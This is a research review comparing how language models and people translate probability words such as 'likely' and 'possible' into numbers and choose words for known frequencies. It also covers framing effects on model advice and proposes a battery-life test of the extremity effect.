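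The human sums fall short because people don't treat the words as mirror images. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive words generally lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts do (phrases with "chance" were the exception). A rule of thumb from Mosteller and Youtz gives a sense of the size of this effect. They found that adding "very" or a negation roughly halves a word's distance from the relevant end of the scale. Suppose "likely" is 70%, which is 30 points from the top. Then "very likely" should be 15 points from the top, "unlikely" 15 points from the bottom and "very unlikely" 7.5 points from the bottom. That gives D = 70 + 15 − 100 = −15 for the plain pair and 85 + 7.5 − 100 = −7.5 for the pair with "very", almost exactly the human figures in the table. (The rule summarizes the same body of data, so the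 agreement is no surprise.)

The models don't follow this rule. Their sum is about −4.3 with or without "very", so the numbers they give for "likely" and "unlikely" are much closer to mirror images than people's are. Individual models vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points for this pair, but the average is still far from −15.

The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 10.7 points more than the human averages (−4.29 − (−15) = 10.7), but D cannot show which word is responsible for the difference. The paper's abstract emphasizes "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions such as" "unlikely" and "improbable".

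Models gave higher numbers than people for both negative and positive words (p < .01 for each), but the paper's tests only weakly support a larger excess for negative words. The excess was 2.1 points larger on average (p = .05 on one test), and the median difference was 0.9 points (p = .067 on another). The difference was not significant when the models also gave explanations. The researchers call the asymmetry suggestive rather than established, and note that 19 models are too few to detect a small effect reliably. The evidence is stronger that explanations reduce whatever asymmetry a model has, since it shrank in 13 of the 19 (p = .006).

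They also use the higher numbers to warn that if a clinical chatbot calls a side effect "unlikely", the patient will infer a lower probability than the chatbot estimated. That would follow if the chatbot used "unlikely" only for the probabilities it gives when asked to translate the word into a number. A translation test can't show that it does, and people, at least, don't use "possible" only for the probability they say it means.

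People may also know an official scale for probability words without applying it. In 1964 Sherman Kent of the CIA published a scale that tied these words to ranges of probability. According to the University of Illinois page, 23 NATO officers were familiar with Kent's scale but did not follow it when they interpreted the words in sentences about events such as a Soviet invasion.

### From a number to a word and back

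Petridis and colleagues tested whether models interpret probability phrases consistently with how they choose them. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that describes that probability. In a separate query, they asked the model what number the phrase represents. If a model calls 30 "unlikely" and then translates "unlikely" as 20, the error is 10 points. Each model repeated this process 150 times.

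Some error is unavoidable, because models tend to use a limited set of numbers. Suppose a model's answers on the return trip take only k different values. The best it can do is place them at the midpoints of k equal stretches of the scale, each 100/k points wide. A randomly chosen number will then be a quarter of that width from the nearest midpoint, on average, so the smallest possible error is

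$$\text{floor}(k) = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

or 5 points for a model with five values.

The other reference point is a model that answers "equally likely" every time, so its returned number is always 50. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100 are 25 points away from 50 on average, so a model with an error above 25 is doing worse than this one. The researchers also shuffled each model's starting and returned numbers 5,000 times to see how often random pairs matched at least as well as the real ones. The last column of the table gives that share.

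| Model | Different values returned (k) | Floor | Average error | Share of shuffles at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | < .0001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | < .0001 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | < .0001 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | .0001 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | .10 |

GPT-5.5 loses less than three points beyond what its limited set of values makes inevitable. For Mistral-7B, random pairs of starting and returned numbers did as well as the real pairs about one time in ten, so there is no good evidence that the number it returned depended on the number it started with. Qwen-14B's returned numbers are clearly related to the starting ones, but its errors are so large that it would have done better to answer 50 every time.

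Larger models seem to have lower error than smaller ones in the same family. The error is 7.61 for the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and 20.69 for the 8-billion one, and it is 5.02 for GPT-5.4 and 26.77 for GPT-5.4-nano. There are only a few models in each family, so this pattern is worth checking but not established. The small Gemma model was also unusually inconsistent in its wording. Given the same number five times, it produced about three different phrases on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always produced the same one.

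A low error shows that a model is consistent with itself, but not that it agrees with people, and the study has no human round trips for comparison. The test also provides little evidence about the extremity effect, because the model is given a single number rather than a distribution to describe. A person who shows the effect with the battery chart could still call 50% "possible" and translate "possible" back to 50%.

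### When the model disagrees with the speaker

When a probability word is used in a statement about something specific, readers' own knowledge of the subject can influence the number they attach to the word. Bare words avoid this problem. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 Americans and ten models sentences of the form "[Speaker] believes it is [probability word] that [statement]" and asked how probable the speaker thinks the statement is. In the first part of the study, nobody could check the statements, such as a claim that a stranger's boss has two pets, so readers could not rely on their own knowledge.

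The study scored models mainly by the percentage of people who gave the same answer. If 30% of people read "likely" as 80%, a model that answers 80% scores 30. A model that always picked the most popular answer would average 27.6 across the study's 14 words. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4, while the average person scored 17.6. Seven of the ten models beat the average person, and two small ones, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did much worse.

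The measure gives higher scores to typical answers, so outscoring people doesn't mean the models understand probability words better. A person with a slightly unusual reading of "doubtful" loses points to a model that gives the typical one. The models' answers also varied less than people's did. A good model's answers therefore resemble those of a typical survey respondent, but asking it a hundred times won't reproduce the disagreements among a hundred people.

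The second part used general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. "Possible" should indicate the same level of confidence whether Maria believes it is possible that the capital of Peru is Lima or that it is some other city. Yet the models gave higher numbers for true statements. Among the six models that had agreed best with people, the difference averaged 7.0 points. For "possible" it was 49.5 points, so the number they gave for that word depended largely on their own knowledge.

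People did this too, but far less. Their agreement with the first part's answers fell by 0.9 points when the statements became checkable, compared with an average of 4.3 points for the models. The result also held for 400 further statements from school science questions. Nine of the ten models showed a significant difference between true and false statements there, ranging from 5.9 to 17.3 points. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

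Belem and colleagues give an example of how this could mislead someone. They asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similarly worded passages. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" the first claim, but that a study suggests a "possible link" for the second. Many human editors would be just as reluctant to repeat the vaccine claim at full strength. But a reader who wants to know how confident the scientists were gets ChatGPT's opinion mixed in with theirs.

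### Earlier tests, and two odd readings

Researchers were testing how language models interpret probability words before ChatGPT. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), Sileo and Moens tested whether models could match these words to the likelihood of statements, and found that the models struggled without extra training on the task.

GPT-4 did much better a year later. In *Use of Probabilistic Phrases in a Coordination Game*, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2023) asked it and 50 New York University participants to put numbers on 23 probability words, in questions about either the side effects of a drug or the prospects of an investment. GPT-4 disagreed with the participants less than the typical participant disagreed with the others. But it spread the words out more, putting two words 10 points apart where people put them a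 little over 8 points apart.

Two answers stood out. In the medical questions GPT-4 read "not certain" as 95%, and explained that the event could be highly probable as long as it was not completely certain. Logically that is fine, since 95% is indeed not certain. As a guide to what a doctor means it is poor, because people tend to use the phrase to draw attention to the chance that something won't happen. But the reading turned out to be a fluke. The researchers reran the medical questions four times, and each time GPT-4 gave a number close to the human one. (It had said 50% in the investment questions.)

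The other was "low risk", for which GPT-4 gave an 85% chance that an investment would increase in value. That is far from people's answer, but the question was awkward because the phrase normally describes the chance of a loss. GPT-4 seems to have answered as if a low-risk investment will probably do well.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal's *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found a weaker match between models and people. It compared several models with the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey on all 17 words. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 words and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "probable", but matched it exactly for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026), an account from the researchers' own institute,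 says the later journal version in *npj Complexity* reports significant differences on 13 words.

Their strangest result is that changing the prompt from English to Chinese moved the median probability assigned to "we doubt" by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 points for GPT-4. Translation may explain the shift, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect". If the models took the sentence to mean "we suspect that they will launch before us", a high number would be reasonable.

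The wording of the English question is also a problem. Tang and colleagues gave the model a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked "with what probability do you think" this would happen. The "you" can be read as asking for the model's own opinion, the same confusion that Belem and colleagues found. This matters little for most of the short sentences, which are fairly neutral. But one of the longer ones is about whether the moon landing was a hoax, and a model told that this is "highly likely" has good reason not to answer 90%.

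Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, illustrates the gap with a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%. The word survey tested only how models read "likely", not when they use it, though a separate experiment in the same study did have GPT-4 choose words. Kejriwal suggests that models may be averaging over conflicting uses of a word in their training data. That could explain why their answers vary so little. It less clearly explains why their numbers are higher than the human figure, which is also an average over people who use the word differently.

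The size of the gap also depends on which human values are used for comparison. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists values based on the participants in Belem and colleagues' study: 80% for "likely", 60% for "possible" and 25% for "unlikely". By these values, a model that reads "likely" as 80% matches humans exactly, and the 51% that Petridis and colleagues found for "possible" is too low instead of too high. D also changes sign, to 80 + 25 − 100 = +5. These values don't refute the older ones, because they come from a different task and may not be averages. But they show that a difference of 10 or 15 points between models and humans can be no larger than the difference between two groups of humans.

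### Inferring a word's value from choices

Unlike these studies, which all asked for the number outright, Wang and colleagues inferred it from models' choices. They offered seven models two lotteries with the same $100 prize. One had a stated chance of winning, such as 35%, and the other described the chance with a probability word, such as "likely". The stated chance ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. If a model chooses the worded lottery when the stated chance is 45% and the other lottery when it is 55%, then "likely" means about 50% for that model. The researchers estimated the percentage at which the model would pick each lottery half of the time by interpolating linearly between the two nearest percentages they had tested.

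For the strongest words, the models' numbers look similar to the ones people give. All seven models gave "almost certain" a probability between 83 and 98%. For weaker words, the models' numbers often differ from people's.

| Word | Human value used by Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| likely | 80 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
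| somewhat likely | 70 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| possible | 60 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| uncertain | 50 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| unlikely | 25 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the values as approximately aligned with human judgments. That is fair for the order of the words but hard to accept for many of the numbers. GPT-5-Mini's value for "possible" is below the lowest percentage on offer, which means that it usually preferred a 5% chance of winning to a "possible" one. Qwen2.5-7B valued "very likely" at 67% and "likely" at 5%, so removing "very" cost the word 62 points. (The extreme values are partly a product of the method. A model that always prefers the stated 5% appears to get 2.5%, halfway between 0 and 5, so the bottom of the table is best read as "under 5%".)

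One explanation is that the models were avoiding vague odds. People often prefer a known chance to an unknown one, even when the unknown one could easily be better. A model with the same preference would reject the worded lottery more often than its reading of the word warrants, so the method would assign the word too low a value. Wang and colleagues did not give people the same choices, so their results can't show whether the models are more averse to vague wording than people are.

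Another explanation for "possible" is closer to how people use the word. Most of Teigen's students used "possible to win" to describe a top prize that only one ticket in 1000 would win. Someone who has heard lotteries described this way has good reason to choose a definite 5% chance over a "possible" win, whatever percentage they would give for the word itself.

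## Which words models choose for known frequencies

In these experiments, researchers give a language model a number, such as a 15% flood risk, or the data behind it, and the model chooses a word to describe the risk. This is a closer test of the extremity effect and the frequency-probability gap than translation tests are, because people show both patterns when they can see the true frequencies.

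Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran such a test for a setup where one program forecasts an event and a language model puts the forecast into words. Forecasting programs that measure their uncertainty often produce many slightly different estimates of a probability, so a typical prompt described a program that predicts catastrophic floods and listed 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model then had to choose two phrases from fixed lists. One described how likely the flood was, on a seven-step list from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The other described how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

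The estimates came from 100 Beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1 that statisticians often use for an unknown probability. Two numbers fix each curve here. The mode m is the value at its peak, and the "prior sample size" s is higher when the estimates cluster more tightly. The usual parameters of the curve follow from them:

$$\alpha = m(s-2)+1, \qquad \beta = (1-m)(s-2)+1$$

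The 100 combinations came from pairing ten modes from 0.05 to 0.95 with ten sample sizes from 50 to 950. Each model received every combination in six contexts (floods, cancer, drug allergy, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights) and at ten settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Repeating each prompt ten times at each setting gave 60,000 prompts for each of nine models. Six of the nine are open models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the averages reflect small models more than the ones most people use.

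### A score based on order

The main score ignores what number a word is supposed to stand for and checks only whether the model uses its words in the right order. It takes every pair of forecasts that received different words. A pair counts as 1 if the forecast with the stronger word also has the higher mode, 0.5 if the modes are equal, and 0 if the order is wrong. Dividing the total J by its maximum gives the share of pairs in the right order, and a penalty then lowers the result for a model that leaves words unused:

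$$\text{score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log g}{\log 7}$$

where g is the number of words the model used. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this calibration, but it has nothing to do with whether a model's answers are right, so "ordering score" is a clearer name.

The penalty for using few words is steep. A model that orders its words perfectly scores 0.36 if it uses two of them, 0.56 if it uses three and 0.92 if it uses six. A program that picked among all seven words at random would get about half the pairs right, incur no penalty and score 0.5. It would therefore beat a model that reliably called low risks "unlikely" and high ones "likely" but used no other words. This makes low scores hard to interpret, but a high score such as 0.96 is much easier to interpret because it requires nearly perfect order and nearly the whole list.

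| Model | Ordering score, likelihood | Ordering score, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

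GPT-5.4 chose one word for each mode and used it every time, although the prompt contained only the raw estimates. The context hardly affected its choices. Five of the small models scored about as well as random picks or worse, but they didn't necessarily answer at random. The share of DeepSeek-R1-7B's repeated answers that match is 0.96 (last column), and it probably gave almost the same answer to everything.

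Raising the temperature slightly improved most models' ordering scores but made their answers less consistent. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that the scores improved because more random output uses a wider vocabulary. But a model that uses only two words can raise its score by adding others more or less at random, so the improvement isn't good evidence of better word choice.

The score also depends on the length of the list. With five words instead of seven, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 and DeepSeek-R1-7B's rose from 0.18 to 0.39. A model that used only four of the five words, in perfect order, would score 0.86, and one that used only three would score 0.68, so GPT-5.4 may simply have left a word or two unused.

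### Do models overstate likelihood?

A model could always use stronger words for higher frequencies and still choose words that are too strong every time. To check for this, the researchers compared each chosen word with published probability ranges, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and measured how far the true mode lay from the middle of the word's range.

GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, which is close to the best any model could do. On the panel's scale, "unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, so a model that calls a 25% risk "unlikely" is right but still 0.08 from the midpoint. If the reference values follow that scale, always choosing the word with the nearest midpoint would give an average error of about 0.06.

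The other models' errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. The paper gives this range for "the other seven models", but eight remain, so one may fall outside it. A model that always answered "about as likely as not" would be off by 0.25. By this measure, most of the small models' words carried very little information about the size of the risk, at least for a reader who takes the words at their official values.

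Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also averaged the errors with their signs, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. The average was negative for all nine models, and they conclude that models systematically overstate likelihood. However, the paper does not define the sign. The conclusion follows if they subtracted the word's midpoint from the true mode, but if they did the reverse, the negative averages would mean that models understate likelihood.

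This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, whose average was −0.01. Among the small models, even a real overstatement could come from answering "likely" to nearly everything. Because the true modes average 0.5, a model that did this would overstate likelihood on average without any tendency to exaggerate a particular risk.

### Words for the spread of a forecast

Eight of the nine models scored lower for describing how uncertain a forecast was than for describing how likely the event was, most by a wide margin. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-7B, did badly at both. The models mostly chose phrases from the middle of the list, such as "somewhat certain", and none used all seven phrases. GPT-5.4 had the best score, at 0.37. The researchers take this as a sign that even leading models lack reliable words for predictive uncertainty.

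The poor result is partly due to the forecasts, none of which was very uncertain. The widest had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which puts most of the estimates for a 45% risk between 31 and 59%, a range few people would call "completely uncertain". Each prompt also showed only one forecast, so a model could not tell that it was one of the widest in the set. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that they may be penalizing models for appropriate restraint.

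Ranking the forecasts by s causes another problem, because readers see the spread of the estimates rather than s itself. At the same s, estimates cluster more tightly near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A forecast with a mode of 0.05 and an s of 50 has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, while one with a mode of 0.45 and an s of 150 has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A model that called the first forecast more certain because its estimates were closer together would lose points. When the researchers rescored the answers by variance, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B from 0.33 to 0.54. Using only three words, but in perfect order, would score about the same as GPT-5.4 did, so narrow vocabulary may again explain some of the remaining shortfall.

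Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also gave the models m and s directly, instead of having them work these out from 100 estimates. No model improved on either task. Several smaller ones got slightly worse, and the differences between contexts shrank. The researchers conclude that the models have difficulty finding the words rather than working out the statistics.

That is convincing for likelihood, where a small model given a mode of 0.15 has nothing left to calculate. It is less convincing for uncertainty, because giving a model a prior sample size of 450 doesn't help if it has no scale for judging whether 450 is high or low.

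### From observations to words

The estimates in the flood prompts were already probabilities. In their second experiment, Tang and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 raw observations. In one prompt, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how probable it was that another specimen from the same population would be below 99. GPT-4 chose from five phrases, ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not".

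Twelve of the 20 heights, or 60%, were below 99. The researchers had assigned 41 to 61% to "maybe" and the range above that, up to 92%, to "likely", so "maybe" was correct. One more height below 99 would have made the answer "likely". Some of GPT-4's errors near such borders may be choices that a sensible person would also make, but the researchers did not give the task to people.

They built 360 prompts by varying the topic, the spread of the numbers, the length of the word list and the interval in question. Then they checked four things:

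- whether the word matched the share of observations in the interval
- whether opposite intervals, such as "below 99" and "above 99", got opposite words
- whether the words stayed in order as the interval grew or shrank
- whether the word changed between neighbouring intervals when, and only when, the observed shares called for a change

GPT-4 did better than random picks on all four checks but scored well below perfect on most of them. It scored almost perfectly on keeping its words in order, but that check allowed it to give the same word for every interval in the series, and it often did. Its score dropped sharply on the last check, which did not allow this.

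People may be unable to pass the check on opposites. Someone who calls a 65% chance "likely" and a 35% chance "maybe" fails it, and people's readings of "likely" and "unlikely" are not symmetric around 50% either.

Telling GPT-4 to compute the probability before choosing a word significantly improved only how often the word matched the observed share. The researchers had expected more improvement, since this kind of instruction helps with many reasoning problems. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-5.4's results on the flood prompts suggest that newer models are far better at choosing a word that fits the data.

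### Probabilities without words

The frequency-probability gap involves numbers as well as words, so it also matters whether a model's numerical probabilities are consistent with each other. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged the candidates' chances in particular states shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 estimates, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio, or that he would win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of a real participant.

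Biden's and Trump's chances of winning Ohio should add up to 100%, a rule called complementarity. People's totals were off by 25 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.004 points. The chances of the four possible combinations of winners in two states should also add up to 100%. GPT-5's totals were off by about 0.1 points, and people's by 125. Since a total can't fall more than 100 points short, a fair number of people's totals must have been above 200%.

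In 18.8% of its judgments about two things both happening, GPT-5 still gave the combination a higher probability than one of its parts, which is impossible. People made this error in 58.5% of their judgments. In more than a third of their errors, people rated the combination as more probable than each part, which GPT-5 almost never did.

The study doesn't show that GPT-5's near-perfect complementarity would hold if it answered each question in a separate conversation. Imannezhad and colleagues limited its memory to the instructions and its last seven answers, to make it more like a person. But the six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5's figure for Trump in Ohio was still in its memory when it gave the one for Biden, and it only had to subtract. The comparison with people is fair, because they also answered these questions close together and still got them wrong. The researchers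 did not vary the length of the memory.

GPT-5 also knew the result of the 2020 election, but hindsight does not explain its good performance. When the researchers moved the questions to 2028, with unnamed candidates and 100 of the simulated participants, the error rate for combinations fell to 12.9%.

Earlier models were much less coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about the weather and politics of 2025, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of them was

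$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with more plus signs than minus signs deviated further. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that psychologists had already proposed for people, in which a judge draws N examples from memory and mixes them with a prior expectation of strength b that pulls every estimate towards 50%:

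$$\text{average estimate} = \frac{N}{N+2b}\,\theta + \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

where θ is the judge's underlying probability. With N = 8 and b = 1, a probability of 10% comes out as 18%, and one of 90% as 82%. Each estimate carries an extra 10 points that only a minus sign can cancel, so the sum above comes out at 0.1 instead of 0.

A pull towards 50% would make a model overrate rare outcomes, which would look like a small frequency-probability gap. But it can't explain the human gap, because people gave about 64% to outcomes with a frequency of about 30%, and a pull towards 50% would not have raised their estimates above 50%.

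GPT-5's coherence gives some reason to expect a smaller gap, or none. If it rated all five battery lives and kept the total at 100%, it couldn't overestimate them all. But people in the battery experiments rated a single value, after calling it "likely" or "possible", and GPT-5 didn't choose or read a probability word in the election task.

### Why these are not which-outcome tasks

In the flood and height prompts, the model chooses a word for a given outcome, whereas in the battery task the participant chooses an outcome for a given word. A model can choose sensible words in the flood and height prompts and still show a strong extremity effect in the battery task.

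Suppose 10% of batteries last 3.5 hours, the maximum, and a model calls this outcome "unlikely" nine times out of ten and "possible" once. A study that collects words would find nothing odd, because "unlikely" describes a 10% chance well, even if the model never uses "possible" for any other battery life. People behave somewhat like this. They seldom choose "possible" on their own, but when they complete a statement containing the word, they usually choose 3.5 hours.

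The existing studies also leave out most of the relevant words. Neither "possible" nor plain "certain" was on the list for the flood prompts or the heights. "Unlikely" was, but a flood either happens or doesn't, so there was no longest or shortest outcome for the word to describe. The heights do have a scale, but GPT-4 was given the interval. The round-trip test in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* starts from a single number rather than a distribution.

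As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have given a language model the which-outcome task, so it is unknown whether models share the extremity effect. The evidence on word choice doesn't allow a confident guess. Among people, the effect is equally strong at all levels of numeracy, according to research that Juanchich and colleagues cite, so even a model with GPT-5's numerical coherence might not be immune.

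### A battery test for models

The test would be easy to run because the human effect appears whether people see a graph, a table or plain text. A prompt could state that of 100 batteries, 10 lasted 1.5 hours, 20 lasted 2 hours, 40 lasted 2.5 hours, 20 lasted 3 hours and 10 lasted 3.5 hours. The model would then complete sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours".

The meaning of an answer depends on the word. The last two columns of the table show what a model would answer if it used the percentages people usually give (about 50% for "possible", 92% for "certain" and 20% for "unlikely") and read the number of hours as "at least" or "exactly" that long.

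| Sentence | Extremity effect | Percentage, "at least" | Percentage, "exactly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible | 3.5 hours | 2.5 or 3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| It is certain | 1.5 hours | 1.5 or 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| It is unlikely | 4 hours or more | 3 or 3.5 hours | 2 or 3 hours |
| There is a 90% chance | none expected | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |

"Possible" gives the clearest result, because only the extremity effect leads to 3.5 hours. "Certain" is the least useful alone, since the "at least" reading can also lead to 1.5 hours. Comparing it with the 90% sentence helps. A model that answers 2 hours for "a 90% chance" and 1.5 for "certain" is probably reading both as "at least". If it answers 2.5 hours for "a 90% chance" and 1.5 for "certain", the word "certain" itself is probably making it choose the minimum. The researcher could also check this by letting the model add "at least", "up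 to" or "exactly" to its sentence, as Juanchich and colleagues did with people.

For "unlikely", only an answer beyond the longest observed battery life is clear evidence that a model shares the human distortion. Juanchich and colleagues found that most people chose a sea-level rise beyond the range when they completed a statement containing "unlikely". They often did so for "the likelihood is low" too, but not for "a small probability". Testing models on all three phrases would show whether their answers also depend on the direction of the phrase.

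A version with percentages is worth running for "unlikely" as well. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which "unlikely" and "unlikely [20% chance]" led people to choose values at the end of the range or beyond it, while "20% chance" and "20% chance [unlikely]" did not. A model that showed the same order effect would match people quite closely. Modal verbs would also be worth testing, since Teigen reports that people say a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5, and a chatbot probably uses "can" far more often than "it is possible that".

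To test for the frequency-probability gap, the researcher would ask a model how many of the 100 batteries lasted a given time and, separately, how probable it is that a battery will last that long. The best time to ask about is 3.5 hours, because the correct probability is 10% whether the model takes it to mean "exactly 3.5" or "at least 3.5". A model that reports 10 batteries but gives a probability of 50% therefore has a gap. (An answer of 100% would suggest that it read the sentence as "up to 3.5".) The most common time, 2.5 hours, is a poor choice even though people badly overestimate its probability. A human-like answer would be about 64%, which is hard to tell apart from 70%, the correct answer for "at least 2.5".

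Some precautions matter more for models than for people. The battery example was published over a decade ago and may be in models' training data, so a fair test needs new products and new numbers. A model like GPT-5.4 may also give the same answer every time it is asked the same question, so asking 100 times can't replace testing 100 participants. Varying the product, the units and the shape of the distribution would be better.

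Juanchich and colleagues suspect that people choose a word first and then infer the probability from it. This is easier to test in models than in people, because a person who has called 3.5 hours "possible" can't forget having done so. A researcher can ask a model for the probability in a fresh conversation and again in one where the model has just completed the sentence. If the model answers 10% in the first and 50% in the second, the word caused the difference.

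## Whether framing, severity and politeness change what models say

People are far more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose success is "quite uncertain", but nobody appears to have published a test of this in language models. The closest studies give the probability as a number and vary whether it is the chance of success or of failure.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 such decisions. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that there will not be one. The chance of success was 20, 40, 60 or 80%, and the models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

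| Model | Answers that differed between gain and loss versions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Between the gain and loss versions, 32.4% of answers differed, but only 0.6% switched between "yes" and "no". In 92% of the changes, the loss version moved the model one step towards caution, from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers gave three of the models the same prompt repeatedly, the answers disagreed about 7% of the time, compared with 34% between gain and loss versions.

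Three people who did not know which version a model had seen rated 140 pairs of answers. They found that answers to the loss version made the decision sound riskier and gave more direct guidance, but did not sound significantly more or less certain.

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, stating both probabilities in one sentence, cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. This was almost guaranteed, because it made the gain and loss prompts identical. It's a sensible way to make a system consistent, but it doesn't show that the model is less sensitive to wording. The second remedy kept the prompts different and added an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing. It reduced the changes only to 22.8%.

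### Reasoning models and framing

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models and 360 Americans choose between gambles. Framing the gambles as gains or losses had little effect on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It affected conversational models much more, and more than it affected people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

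Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models in that study, yet it changed about a third of its answers in Zhang and colleagues' study. The tasks may explain the discrepancy, because reasoning may protect a model from framing only when there is something to calculate. A model can calculate the value of a 70% chance of $100, but not the value of a 60% chance of "a positive financial outcome".

Framing can have a large effect on models that answer directly. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) offered models a choice between saving a third of the people or property at risk for certain and gambling on saving everything. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses. Giving the models more information about the options usually narrowed this gap, but most of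 the added details counted against the gamble, so the gap may have narrowed because the models had more reason to play safe. GPT-4o-mini's gap instead grew from 60 points with no extra information to 66 points with the most.

How a patient phrases a question seems to matter less. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) asked models whether treatments work, and their average agreement rate was 76.1% for neutral questions and 71.5% for framed ones. The gap was about the same whether the questions used plain language or medical terms.

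### Why this is only indirect evidence on directionality

Zhang and colleagues' loss version negates the event ("will not lead to") and changes the number from 60 to 40. A change of directionality, such as from "it is possible that the treatment will help" to "it is not certain that the treatment will help", keeps the event the same and involves no number. A model could respond to the negated event or the different number and still treat "possible" and "not certain" as plain labels for probabilities.

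In people, at least, negating the event affects attention in much the same way as using a negative word. Juanchich and colleagues showed each of 802 British adults one of four forecasts about global warming reaching 3°C and asked whether the forecast drew their attention to this happening or not happening.

| Forecast | Attention to it happening |
|---|---|
| A 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 79% |
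| A small probability that it will reach 3°C | 75% |
| Likely that it will not reach 3°C | 39% |
| Unlikely that it will reach 3°C | 34% |

If the same holds for models, they should also give more cautious advice after negative probability words. This prediction is tentative because it extends a finding about people's attention to models' decisions. A shift in attention need not change a decision, and the four forecasts left people about equally concerned.

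### Severe illnesses and anxious patients

People read a probability word as stronger when the outcome is worse. It is unclear whether models do the same, because the main study of severity mostly measured whether they would give a number at all. In that study, Jackson and colleagues asked four chatbots what ten probability words meant, and varied how severe the illness was and whether the patient sounded anxious. The odds of getting no number were 3.25 times as high for severe illnesses and 4.63 times as high for anxious patients.

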